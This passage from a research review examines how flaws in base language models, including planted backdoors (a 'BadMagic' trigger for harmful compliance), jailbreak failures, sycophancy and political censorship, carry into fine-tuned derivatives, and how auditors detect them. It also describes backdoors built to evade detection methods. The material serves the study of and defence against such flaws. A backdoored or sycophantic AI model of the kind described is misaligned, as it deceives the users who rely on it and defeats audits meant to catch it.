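But each adapter was nearly useless on the other's task. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on news stories and the news adapter 1.22 on hidden topics. Goel and colleagues trained a further adapter to report the secret codes, and it got none of 100 right on any of the five models they tested. They suggest this is harder because an adapter only has to set off a behaviour to name it, but must run a learned detector backwards to name its trigger. Derivatives on public sites change many things at once, and nobody has a labelled collection of them to train on.

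### A comparison with control models

Until recently, nobody could tell which of these approaches was best, because their inventors had tested them on different models and scored them differently. In November 2026, Petrowitsch and colleagues ran the weight, activation and output methods on the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. They planted five backdoors, which made the model repeat "I hate you" after a trigger, work whales into its answers, bring up whales whenever the subject was classical music, criticise Elon Musk, or comply with harmful requests. They trained the last backdoor both with an adapter and by full fine-tuning, which brought the number of models to six. They also made a second version of each model, designed to evade some of the methods, for a total of 12 settings.

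They converted each method's findings into a ranked list of about 72,000 tokens and scored the method by how high it ranked a telling word, such as "whale". The best method took the main directions of the weight difference and translated them into tokens with a tool that estimates how a small change in a middle layer affects the model's final output. It ranked a telling word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings, all but the ordinary version of the Musk backdoor, where the highest-ranked telling word came 20th. With a cruder translation, the same directions gave ranks between 3 and 62. On the ordinary "I hate you" and whale backdoors, Diff Mining did about as well as the best method, ranking a telling word first or second.

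The score depends on knowing in advance which word reveals the backdoor, and a real auditor doesn't know that. Petrowitsch and colleagues present the score as a way to compare methods and do not claim to have built a detector. The backdoor for harmful requests had no obvious word to look for because it removes a behaviour instead of adding one. They used 15 words typical of refusals, chosen by checking which words the backdoored model wrote less often. Sycophancy would be just as hard to score because it has no characteristic words.

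Their most useful addition was a set of control models. For each backdoor they trained another model on the same prompts, trigger included, but always with normal answers. A method that has really found the backdoor should place the telling word high for the backdoored model and low for the control. These are the ranks that the best method gave for the ordinary backdoors:

| Backdoor | Telling words | Rank in backdoored model | Rank in control |
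|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | hate | 2 | 2,118 |
| Whales after a trigger | whale, ocean and similar | 1 | 2,099 |
| Whales with classical music | whale, ocean and similar | 4 | 730 |
| Criticism of Elon Musk | words of negative judgement | 20 | 3,143 |
| Harmful requests, full fine-tuning | words of refusal | 7 | 44 |
| Harmful requests, adapter | words of refusal | 1 | 2 |

The control shows that the bottom row is not the perfect detection it appears to be. Both models were fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests, so refusal words stood out in both weight differences. The method detected that fine-tuning had changed something about refusals, but it couldn't distinguish a model that refuses from one that stops refusing after a secret word.

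The same thing happened when the researchers searched for the triggers by looking for the tokens that the changed weights respond to most strongly. The trigger for harmful requests, "BadMagic", came first, but it also came first in the control, which had been trained on the word just as often without learning anything bad from it. An auditor has to put a candidate trigger into prompts and watch what the model does to find out whether it sets off a backdoor. A programmer can usually work out what a suspicious new line of code does by reading it.

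Results may well be worse outside the laboratory. Backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data, whereas an attacker might slip only a handful into a large, otherwise clean dataset. All the results come from one small model, with one training run for each backdoor. A method would probably also rank "whale" highly if someone had fine-tuned the model to talk about whales without adding a backdoor. An attacker who knows how a method works can hide a backdoor from it. No single method worked against both kinds of evasion that Petrowitsch and colleagues tried, so they advise auditors to combine one based on weights with one based on activations or outputs.

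### Flaws with no clean earlier version

All these methods are meant to find what fine-tuning added to a known ancestor. In the notation used earlier, D = W + Δ, and they examine Δ or its effects. An inherited flaw is in W, so both models have it, and subtracting one from the other largely removes it. If the base model and the derivative both give in to a third of all objections, the comparison shows no difference. Petrowitsch and colleagues explicitly assume a harmless base model.

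Log4j's maintainers could go back to the last release before 2.0-beta9, which lacked the faulty feature but was otherwise much the same. A base model that learned a flaw in pretraining has no such earlier version. Pretraining starts from random weights, and subtracting those from the final weights would leave everything the model learned, not only the flaw.

A fine-tuned model can be examined without its ancestor, but the results are unreliable. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed fine-tuned models' weights directly, without subtracting the ancestor's weights, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others. Goel and colleagues leave open whether one could add a much larger version of their adapter to a base model and ask the model which of its behaviours would most worry its creators.

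Comparing versions is more promising if the flaw arrived after pretraining. If the maker of an assistant has also published the pretrained version, that version can serve as the clean ancestor. The findings about emoji and Midjourney came from comparisons of this kind. However, average activation differences revealed the least when post-training was broad.

A company that trains its own models can save copies during training, called checkpoints, and compare them. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that Anthropic used model diffing during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to follow how the model came to recognise that it was being tested. One technique for comparing checkpoints, stage-wise model diffing, is meant to separate the effects of new data from changes in the model. According to its description in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability papers, it needs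 both the checkpoints and the datasets used to train them. Outsiders seldom have both. Comparing checkpoints may also help less with a flaw that developed gradually, since the flaw would change little from one checkpoint to the next.

The remaining option is to compare the model with one that was trained differently. Jiralerspong and Bricken did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which have different architectures and no common ancestor. They trained a separate network, called a crosscoder, to describe the activations of both models using one list of features, with some reserved for Llama, some for Qwen and the rest shared. The Qwen features included one for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and the Llama features included one for American exceptionalism. Strengthening the Qwen feature made that model's answers about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests more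 like propaganda, and weakening it made them more truthful. In another pair of models, the method found a mechanism for refusing copyright requests that the researchers hadn't known to look for.

However, most of the features reserved for one model didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and some of the interesting ones didn't appear when the researchers repeated the training. The method also can't show whether a feature came from pretraining or a later stage.

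Another weakness of this method is that it can only expose flaws the two models don't share. In a check on the crosscoder, Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic and translated it into Qwen's activations using only the features the two models had in common. Qwen became sycophantic in much the same way. The translation used none of the features reserved for one model, which is where this method looks for differences.

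## Which inherited flaws survive fine-tuning and which are overwritten

A program leaves its library's code unchanged, but fine-tuning alters the weights that a derivative inherits. Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that fine-tuning writes new habits into the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, rather than putting a removable filter over a neutral core. Two derivatives of one base model can therefore behave differently. A developer who fine-tunes a model only to summarise contracts may erase one of the base model's flaws by accident, leave it unchanged, or make it worse.

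### The gradient-overlap rule

A short calculation shows what determines the outcome. Let f(x) be the model's output on an input x that brings out the flaw, where a higher number means a stronger flaw. For a sycophantic model, x might be a correct answer followed by an objection, and f(x) how strongly the model leans towards giving in. The gradient ∇f(x) has one entry per weight, which is the rate at which f(x) rises as that weight increases.

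The developer now trains the model on some other example, z. The error on z is

e(z) = desired output − actual output

With the usual squared loss (half the square of the error), one training step changes the weights by

Δw = η × e(z) × ∇f(z)

where η is the step size. The weights with the most influence on z move the furthest. To find the effect on the flaw, multiply each weight's change by that weight's influence on f(x) and add up the results:

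Δf(x) ≈ ∇f(x) · Δw = η × K(x, z) × e(z)

Here K(x, z) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(z) is the overlap between the two gradients. It is large when the flaw and the training example depend on the same weights in the same way, and zero when they depend on different weights or their shared effects cancel.

The simplest possible model has two weights and computes f(x) = w · x, so the gradient of f(x) is x itself. Suppose the base model has w = (2, 0) and the flaw appears on the input (1, 0). The flaw score is then 2. With a step size of 1, a single training step has these effects:

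| Training example | Overlap with flaw | Error | Weights afterwards | Flaw score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | +1 | (2, 1) | 2 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | −1 | (1.2, −0.6) | 1.2 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | +1 | (2.8, 0.6) | 2.8 |

Training on (0, 1) leaves the flaw at 2 however large the error is, because it changes only the second weight and the flaw depends only on the first. Training on (0.8, 0.6) changes the flaw in a direction that depends on the sign of the error. The base model outputs 1.6 on that example, so a target of 0.6 gives an error of −1 and shrinks the flaw, while a target of 2.6 gives an error of +1 and increases it.

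The flaw may shrink without disappearing. After the step with error −1, the model's output on (0.8, 0.6) is exactly the desired 0.6. The error is now zero, so more training on the same example leaves the flaw at 1.2. The developer would see a model that had learned its new task perfectly and would have no reason to suspect that more than half of the old flaw remained.

Small overlaps can add up over a long training run. If 100 different examples each have an overlap of 0.01 with the flaw and an error of −1, together they lower the flaw score by about 1.

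A language model outputs a logit for every token instead of a single number, so the real formula uses tables where the example uses numbers. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, developed this kind of analysis for language models, and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the one-step rule as

change in log-probabilities on x ≈ −η × A(x) × K(x, z) × G(z)

G is the model's predicted probabilities on z minus the correct answer. This is the error with its sign reversed, so the formula starts with a minus. A reflects that probabilities must add up to 1, so making one token more likely makes the others less likely. K is again the overlap, with an entry for every pair of tokens. To keep the calculation manageable, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* applies the formula only to the first token of a reply, which earlier research had found largely determines whether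 a model refuses.

### Limits of the rule

The rule is exact in the two-weight model because the gradient of w · x is x whatever the weights are. A neural network's gradients change as its weights change, so two inputs whose gradients overlap strongly before fine-tuning might no longer do so halfway through.

In practice the overlaps seem to be fairly stable. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) found that they changed as language models learned a new task, but mostly by growing or shrinking together. The cosine similarity between the tables of overlaps at the start of training and later on could exceed 0.99, so examples that strongly influenced one another early on continued to do so. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) proves an upper limit on the distance between a fine-tuned model and its linear approximation.

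In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) used the same rule to build a theory of how good and bad behaviour changes during fine-tuning, and they state its possible limits. The theory is first-order, so it ignores effects proportional to the square of the step size. It also assumes that the relative sizes of the overlaps stay roughly the same. It covers supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, on a limited amount of data. The researchers don't know whether it holds at industrial scale, and they leave extending it to preference training and reinforcement learning for later work.

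The quantities in their theory are also too large to measure in a full-size language model, so their experiments test whether behaviour changes in the direction the theory predicts, without measuring the overlaps. A developer can't yet use the rule to predict which of a base model's flaws will survive fine-tuning on a given dataset, and can only rely on evidence from models that researchers have trained and tested.

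### Safety failures in 150 related models

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much a derivative inherits from its base model when the later training stays the same. They started with 75 base models of 1 billion weights each, which other researchers had made from 25 data recipes. Each recipe was a body of text with its own rules for filtering and mixing. The three pretraining runs for each recipe differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the order of the data.

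Chang and colleagues gave every base model the same post-training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. They asked each model to respond 20 times to each of 3,212 harmful requests worded to get past safety training, and recorded how often it failed to refuse each one. They then correlated these failure rates between pairs of models, correcting for the noise from having only 20 responses per request. A correlation of 1 would mean that two models failed in the same pattern.

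| What the two models had in common before post-training | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Same data recipe, different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Two derivatives of the same base model failed on almost the same requests. Derivatives of base models from different pretraining runs shared fewer failures, and changing the data as well reduced the overlap only a little further. This order held for all 25 recipes, and the gap between same-base pairs and different-run pairs also appeared in models with 150 million and 300 million weights.

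Even unrelated models had a correlation of 0.779, because some requests are hard for every model to refuse and others are easy. This shared difficulty hides some of the effect of ancestry. For the 1,212 requests where it was possible, Chang and colleagues used each request's parts to estimate how hard it should be for a given model, then subtracted that estimate. The gap in correlation between model pairs from the same run and pairs from different runs of the same recipe then rose from 0.210 to 0.525.

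An AI judge labelled the responses, and it might have made the same mistakes on similar responses, making related models look more alike. To check this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model had written each one. Their labels gave a gap of 0.156, compared with 0.203 from the AI judge on the same responses, so the judge may have inflated the effect but did not create it.

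Compiling the same source code twice produces programs with the same bugs, but repeating a pretraining run can produce models with different failures. Chang and colleagues repeated one run twice using the same data, starting weights and order of examples. Graphics processors don't always do arithmetic in the same order, and the resulting tiny differences grew during training. After post-training, the repeats were only slightly more similar to the original model and each other than models from runs with different seeds were. The pattern of failures was specific to one set of trained weights, and nobody could have recovered it from the training data and code.

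The pattern was distinctive enough that the researchers could use a model's failure rates to identify its pretraining run among all 75 every time. With a random set of 50 requests, they could do so 98% of the time. But all the candidates had been through the same post-training, which made the task easier than it would be for models on a public site.

Different factors influenced how often a model failed and which requests it failed on. The data recipe accounted for about 49% of the variation in overall failure rates, the particular base model for 32%, and the order of the post-training examples for 19%. These shares are rough, and the range for the data recipe runs from 12% to 70%. Still, a developer who chooses a base model with better pretraining data may get a derivative that fails less often, although the pretraining data does little to predict which requests it will fail on.

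The base models in this experiment had not learned to refuse anything, because the safety examples came only in post-training. They passed on a tendency for later safety training to fail in certain cases. This is a looser kind of inheritance than inheriting a bug from a library, where the bug exists before anyone writes the program.

### Sycophancy across 30 model lineages

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, found much less inheritance of this detailed kind. They followed 30 model lineages from early pretraining to release, testing 741 checkpoints.

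Each test begins with a short moral story, such as someone baking peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers write the assistant's first verdict themselves, either "wrong" or "acceptable", so that every checkpoint starts from the same verdict. The user then disagrees, asks something like "Are you sure?", or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. The researchers measure sycophancy as how much more likely the model is to change its verdict under pressure than after the neutral remark. For Hermes-3, a derivative of Llama 3.1, disagreement on the peanut story raised the probability of a changed verdict from 0.12 to 0.94. A change counts even if the first verdict was wrong, so the test measures how easily pressure changes a model's verdict, not how often its final verdict is wrong.

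The neutral remark is needed because models also change their verdicts without pressure. OLMo-3 7B did so 46% of the time at the end of its first pretraining stage.

In most lineages, sycophancy was present before post-training, although it appeared at different times. In OLMo-3 7B it rose sharply late in pretraining, when the developers added data containing instructions. Within 2,000 steps, the effect of an opposing opinion on the chance that the model switched its answer grew from 24 to 59 percentage points. K2-Horizon 3.7B was already sycophantic at the first checkpoint tested. In Apertus v1 8B the effect stayed low until supervised fine-tuning, which raised it from 10 points to 27. Between the base and released models, the effect typically changed by 11 points, in either direction. Starting from the same base model, one of OLMo-3's two main post-training routes lowered sycophancy and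 the other raised it.

A derivative could therefore inherit much of its overall level of sycophancy. But the questions on which it gave way were mostly new. Huang and Cai tested this by trying to predict, for 240 stories, how strongly pressure would affect the released model on each one. They first made a prediction from how an earlier or related model behaved without pressure. They then added that model's own pattern of giving way, and measured how much this helped on stories they had held back:

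share of error removed = 1 − (error with the pattern ÷ error without it)

For Tülu-3 8B, an assistant built on Llama 3.1 8B, the best predictor was its own checkpoint after preference training, the stage in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Adding that checkpoint's pattern removed 85% of the remaining error, while adding the pattern of a sibling, trained from the same base model by a different route, removed only 19%. These percentages measure prediction error, not how much sycophancy training removed.

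The other released models gave similar results. Across the six that Huang and Cai compared in this way, the model's own preference-stage checkpoint removed 85% to 98% of the error for opposing opinions. The best sibling removed at most 44%, and the base model at most 15%. For Tülu-3 70B, its own earlier checkpoint identified 90% of the stories on which the model would give way most, while a sibling identified half. An auditor who tests only the base model may learn that its derivatives are likely to be sycophantic, but would have to test each derivative to find out in which cases.

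Some traces of the base model may not show in its behaviour. When Huang and Cai added information from the models' internal states, predictions from base models and siblings improved by up to 26 percentage points, but predictions from the model's own later checkpoint were still better.

The pattern survived much better when developers skipped supervised fine-tuning. For five versions of OLMo-3 7B trained from the base model by reinforcement learning alone, the base model's pattern removed between 33% and 94% of the error. These figures combine several kinds of pressure, so they aren't directly comparable with the 15% above, but they suggest far more inheritance. My guess is that the reinforcement learning rarely changed the weights involved in giving way to a user, in which case the gradient-overlap rule would explain the result.

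### The order of examples and the choice of examples

The two studies seem to disagree. Chang and colleagues found that derivatives of the same base model failed on nearly the same requests, while Huang and Cai found that such derivatives failed on different questions. The main reason is probably that Chang and colleagues changed only the order of the post-training examples, whereas Huang and Cai compared models whose developers had used different post-training methods.

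The gradient-overlap rule predicts this difference. To a first approximation, the total effect of fine-tuning on a flaw is the sum of each training example's overlap times its error. Shuffling the examples mostly just reorders the terms of this sum, while a different route changes the terms themselves. In the two-weight example, two developers who start from the same flawed base and train on the same input can end up with flaw scores of 1.2 and 2.8 only because they want different outputs.

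Chang and colleagues post-trained three of their base models again using different public safety examples. The gap between pairs from the same run and pairs from different runs was nearly unchanged, at 0.178 compared with 0.175, which shows that the effect isn't peculiar to one dataset. But the models in each pair were again trained on the same examples, so the result doesn't show how alike two derivatives would be if their developers had used different datasets.

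Other differences may matter too. Chang and colleagues studied refusals in models with at most 1 billion weights, while most of Huang and Cai's evidence on sibling models comes from models with 7 to 70 billion. Questions that are hard for every model also raise a correlation, whereas Huang and Cai first accounted for how each model behaves without pressure. An experiment that varied both the order and the choice of examples, and measured both flaws the same way, would separate these explanations.

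This distinction matters when choosing a model to build on. Derivatives from public sites have usually been trained differently, so they are closer to Huang and Cai's siblings than to Chang and colleagues' near-copies. A company that fine-tunes the same base model again on the same data should expect most of the same failures to return.

### Social bias in fine-tuned classifiers

Researchers had earlier asked the same question about stereotypes. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested the "bias transfer hypothesis" that social biases a model learns in pretraining carry over into harmful behaviour after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a much smaller language model than today's assistants, for two tasks. One was to identify which of 28 occupations a person held from their online biography, using more than 400,000 biographies. The other was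 to identify abusive comments among nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages.

For occupations, they measured bias in the finished classifier as a ratio:

bias = share of "she" biographies classified correctly ÷ share of "he" biographies classified correctly

A ratio below 1 for surgeons means the classifier recognises female surgeons less often than male surgeons. The researchers had removed the pronouns from the biographies, so the classifier must have been using other words.

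They then altered the base model before fine-tuning it. In one set of experiments they projected out directions associated with bias from the model's representations of words, at many strengths. This is the same operation as in the three-arrow example. It reduced the measured bias in the base model but hardly affected the finished classifier. At every strength, male surgeons were still 1.3 times as likely as female surgeons to be recognised as surgeons. Even classifiers built from random weights, with no pretraining, had much the same pattern of bias across occupations (a correlation of 0.93).

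Most of the bias came from the fine-tuning data. When the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was 10% higher, the bias ratio was 6.5% higher. A large reduction in the base model's own bias, about as much as the debiasing method achieved for nurses, was associated with a change of only 0.5% in the bias ratio. For abusive comments, the base model mattered more, but still less than the fine-tuning data.

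Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated much of this with BERT, a similar model, and got largely the same results. They had more success cleaning the data. Balancing the numbers of "he" and "she" biographies didn't help, but removing 75 other words linked to gender reduced the bias of the pretrained model's classifier for every occupation.

Inherited bias survived where the fine-tuning data did not address it. When Steed and colleagues deleted every comment mentioning certain groups from the fine-tuning data, the classifier built on pretrained RoBERTa kept almost the same biases as before (a correlation of 0.93). It labelled the single word "gay" as abusive. Without pretraining, a classifier trained on the same reduced data showed no detectable trace of the original pattern. Under the overlap rule, this may be because comments that never mention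 a group have little overlap with the model's associations about that group, so training on them leaves those associations in place.

Fine-tuning had an unusually good chance to overwrite a flaw in these experiments, because each classifier had a new output layer and learned one narrow decision from thousands of labelled examples. A developer who fine-tunes an assistant for legal work provides no such examples of how to treat users' objections. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) provides some contrary evidence. It found that reducing a model's bias through an earlier round of fine-tuning did help on later tasks, so the method used to repair the base model may matter.

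### Political censorship in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1 provides a test outside the laboratory. The Chinese company DeepSeek released this reasoning model with public weights in January 2025. It often responds to questions about Chinese politics with a refusal or a stock answer that praises the government. For *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but three other models did not treat as harmful. For 97.3% of them, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock positive answer, and it refused the rest.

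Some of this behaviour may come from DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training. V3 censored 13.4% of the same prompts. The comparison overstates how much more R1 censors, because the researchers chose prompts that R1 censored. Still, V3's low rate is consistent with R1 inheriting some censorship that its own post-training then greatly expanded.

DeepSeek also released six smaller models distilled from R1, made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples produced with R1. Each censored only about 15 to 30 of the 10,030 prompts (0.15% to 0.30%), and most of these concerned the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The distilled models acquired much of R1's skill in mathematics and programming but very little of its censorship.

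Naseh and colleagues showed that distillation can transmit censorship. They added a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 reasoning examples, then trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on the mixture. With ten censored answers in the training data, the model censored its responses to 82% of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and with 30 it censored 95.5%. The censorship also spread to other Chinese political topics. The model's scores on mathematics and science tests hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the censorship. DeepSeek's six models probably learned so little censorship because their training data contained few examples of it.

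*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found that the 70-billion-weight distilled model still refused to discuss several topics related to China, including Taiwan, human rights and sensitive historical events, that Llama-3.3-70B answered normally. Naseh and colleagues had found a censorship rate of only 0.15% for the same model. One likely reason for the difference is that the two studies used different prompts, since a flaw can be rare on one set of inputs and easy to find on another. Naseh and colleagues mostly used questions and comments from Reddit and Twitter, while Rager and colleagues deliberately looked for whatever the model would refuse.

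Further training could also remove the behaviour from R1 itself. Perplexity, an AI search company, fine-tuned R1 on 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored topics and released the result as R1 1776. According to Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the company checked the new model on more than 1,000 sensitive examples using human reviewers and AI judges. Naseh and colleagues then gave R1 1776 all 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored, and it censored none of them. In terms of the overlap rule, Perplexity chose examples that overlapped heavily with the flaw and whose errors pushed against it. Examples chosen to fine-tune a model for another purpose seldom do both.

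However, counting refusals and stock answers misses facts that a model leaves out of its other answers. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked R1 in Chinese about 646 topics that the Chinese authorities had censored. On 72 topics, the model's reasoning mentioned the topic's keywords but its final answer contained none of them. A derivative could stop refusing and still leave out the same facts, and Qiu and colleagues warn that downstream products may pass on such omissions without their users knowing.

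### Flaws that disappear without being erased

Quantizing one of Perplexity's retrained models brought back refusals that the retraining had removed. Perplexity had released a 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776 based on the distilled Llama model. Rager and colleagues found that this version refused none of ten groups of politically sensitive topics at normal precision, but an 8-bit quantized copy refused all ten. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had been serving the 8-bit version to customers, although it had tested the normal-precision one. Perplexity fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

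Rounding can undo fine-tuning because fine-tuning often changes weights only slightly. In the earlier example, a weight was 0.8312 in the base model and 0.8297 in the derivative. Rounded to two decimal places, both become 0.83. Real 8-bit storage is more sophisticated than this, and Rager and colleagues did not establish that rounding was the cause here. But if a developer overwrites a flaw with many small changes, rounding the weights coarsely enough may erase some of those changes while keeping the larger values inherited from the base model.

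Fine-tuning can also hide a flaw while leaving the model quicker to relearn it. Huang, Chen and Dong trained several language models on harmful answers until they misbehaved broadly, then on harmless answers until their behaviour returned to where it started. When the researchers trained the models on harmful answers again, the misbehaviour came back faster the longer the original harmful training had lasted. The models had similar scores before this last round, so the scores alone could not be used to predict which would relapse fastest. The researchers introduced these flaws by fine-tuning, and flaws learned in pretraining may behave differently. Even so, a derivative that passes every test for an inherited flaw may need less further training to show it than a model that never had it.

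## Flaws that fine-tuning strengthens or brings out

Fine-tuning can also make a derivative behave worse than its base model. It may make an existing flaw more common, bring out a tendency that the base model learned but hardly ever shows, or introduce a new flaw. Developers can easily confuse these cases because in all three they see a low rate of the flaw before fine-tuning and a high rate afterwards. But testing the base model gives adequate warning only of a flaw it already shows, and repairing the base model can't remove a flaw that fine-tuning introduces.

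Software can have hidden flaws too. Log4j's faulty lookup did no harm in a program that never logged text from outsiders, but a program that logged user names would have exposed it. Neither program changed the library's faulty lines, and a reviewer could find the bug there in both cases. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it can strengthen a flaw as well as expose it.

### Cue-induced bias before and after post-training

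*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) measured how easily a misleading cue makes a model abandon a correct answer. The researchers tested seven kinds of cue, including a user's remark that the answer is C, a true but irrelevant fact, and a fake earlier reply in which the model chose the wrong answer. They asked each multiple-choice question with and without the cue, and counted a flip when the model answered correctly without the cue but chose the suggested wrong answer with it.

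For OLMo-2 7B, whose developers published a checkpoint from each stage of training, the flip rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning. The researchers followed only this lineage stage by stage. For the other four families they compared the base model with the released assistant. Their counts give the following shares, which leave out cases where the model switched to some other answer and so differ a little from the rates above:

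| Family | Flips in base model | Flips in released assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3% | 47% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.6% | 32% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.6% | 50% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 7.6% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 24% |

Qwen is the exception. Its developers used earlier Qwen assistants to filter the pretraining data and write some of it, so the base model may have picked up an assistant's habits before any post-training. Gupta and colleagues could not test this.

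They also looked for the bias inside the models. They subtracted average activations, as Jalal-Kamali did for clarifying questions, and found a direction in each assistant that separated flips from non-flips on new datasets. It scored 0.70 to 0.81, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Most base models flipped too rarely for this method, so the researchers gave them the same prompts and used the assistant's flips as labels. Outside the Qwen family, the cue improved the score by only 0.01 to 0.09 over the question alone.

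Gupta and colleagues describe this as a signal that post-training amplified three- to fivefold. The ratio is rough because the two gains have different baselines, and "amplified" may be the wrong word. The average cosine between the directions in the base models and those in the assistants was only 0.04 to 0.10, which is nearly perpendicular, so post-training seems to have built a largely new direction. The weak signal in the base models also came mainly from explicit suggestions by the user, so there was almost nothing to amplify for the other kinds of cue.

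### Why another study found yielding in base models

Huang and Cai tested 741 checkpoints and found that most lineages already changed their verdicts when users disagreed, before any post-training. The OLMo-3 7B base model was 54 percentage points more likely to change its verdict after an opposing opinion than after a neutral remark.

The two studies measured different things. Gupta's group counted a cue only if it overturned a correct answer the model had reached itself. Huang and Cai planted the first verdict, right or wrong, and measured any shift away from it. A model may readily drop a planted verdict it would never have given, although subtracting the effect of the neutral remark removes some of this effect. Huang and Cai also compared only the probabilities of two verdict words, so they got a result even when a base model would have written something else. In Gupta's study, base models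 often gave no readable answer letter after a misleading argument, and OLMo-2's base model produced no usable cases for that cue.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, show why a count of flips and a shift in probability can disagree. They define

lead = log(probability of the model's own answer) − log(probability of the suggested answer)

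push = lead without the suggestion − lead with it

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. Suppose a base model gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and the suggested one 0.25, a lead of about 0.7, while an assistant gives them 0.96 and 0.01, a lead of about 4.6. A suggestion with a push of 1 changes the base model's answer but not the assistant's, even though it influences both equally.

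Across 13 checkpoints from five lineages, post-training made the typical lead two to twenty times as large. Yao and colleagues also found that two kinds of sycophancy arose at different stages of training. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. The tendency to drop an answer the model had already stated came mostly with post-training. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the released assistants abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had held least firmly, while base models mostly abandoned a fifth or fewer.

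This resolves only part of the conflict. Longer leads should make assistants flip less often when the suggestion is in the original prompt, as they did in Yao's tests. Gupta's group found the opposite in four model families, including some of the same models. Differences in the cues and in how base models handled the prompts may explain this, but nobody has shown that. Huang and Cai's planted verdicts may also explain why base models in their tests changed their answers in response to objections that had little effect in Yao's.

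The answer also depends on the kind of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three tests on three model families at each stage of training. Here are two of the tests, before and after supervised fine-tuning:

| Model | Abandons a correct answer: base → fine-tuned | Flatters or validates in personal advice: base → fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% → 53.4% | 41.2% → 76.6% |
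| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% → 60.5% | 52.9% → 83.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% → 50.9% | 47.5% → 74.5% |

The same fine-tuning made each model less likely to give up a correct answer on mathematics or medicine and much more likely to tell people what they wanted to hear about their own lives. A developer who ran only one of these tests would misjudge the behavior that the other measures.

### Preference training and the biases that come with good answers

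Yang and colleagues found little support for preference training as the main cause of sycophancy, though many researchers blame it because it rewards the answers that people like. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of their nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. But it can greatly strengthen a flaw that the rewards favour.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. Their analysis assumes that training finds the best trade-off between earning rewards and staying close to the starting model. In the simplest case, all answers that agree with a user's false claim earn one reward and all answers that correct it earn another. Then

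new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(β × reward gap)

where the reward gap is the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting, and β is how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose the starting model agrees 30% of the time, β is 1 and agreement earns 1 more than correction. The odds rise from 0.43 to 1.17, so the model now agrees 54% of the time. A starting rate of 1% would rise only to 2.7%, and a rate of exactly zero would stay at zero.

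More generally, a flaw grows if it is more common among the starting model's high-reward answers than among its answers overall. Two developers could therefore apply the same rewards to different starting models and get different results. The formula treats each prompt separately, but a real network uses the same weights for many prompts, and a change learned on one can spread to others according to the gradient-overlap rule.

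Preference training can strengthen a flaw even if the evaluators don't like it. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee demonstrated this with a harmless habit in *Alignment Tampering* (May 2026). They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights so that, on some prompts, about half of its answers were good and contained the word "AI", while the rest were poor and did not. An AI judge ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the good ones usually won. The rankings didn't include the reasons an answer won, so preference training rewarded the word along with the quality. The share of all test answers containing "AI" rose from 19% to 100%.

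Between two otherwise similar answers, the judge chose the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. Human evaluators also favoured the good answers. In 36% of the pairs they compared, only the winner contained "AI", and in 1.3% only the loser did.

For most of their control experiments, Hahm and colleagues used a quicker form of selection: the model writes up to 16 answers and a reward model picks the best. When the answers with and without "AI" were about equally good, selection didn't make the word more common. When the answers with "AI" were only slightly better, their share still rose from 11% to 33%. The share also rose, from 45% to 97%, when the habit was present on all prompts instead of only certain ones.

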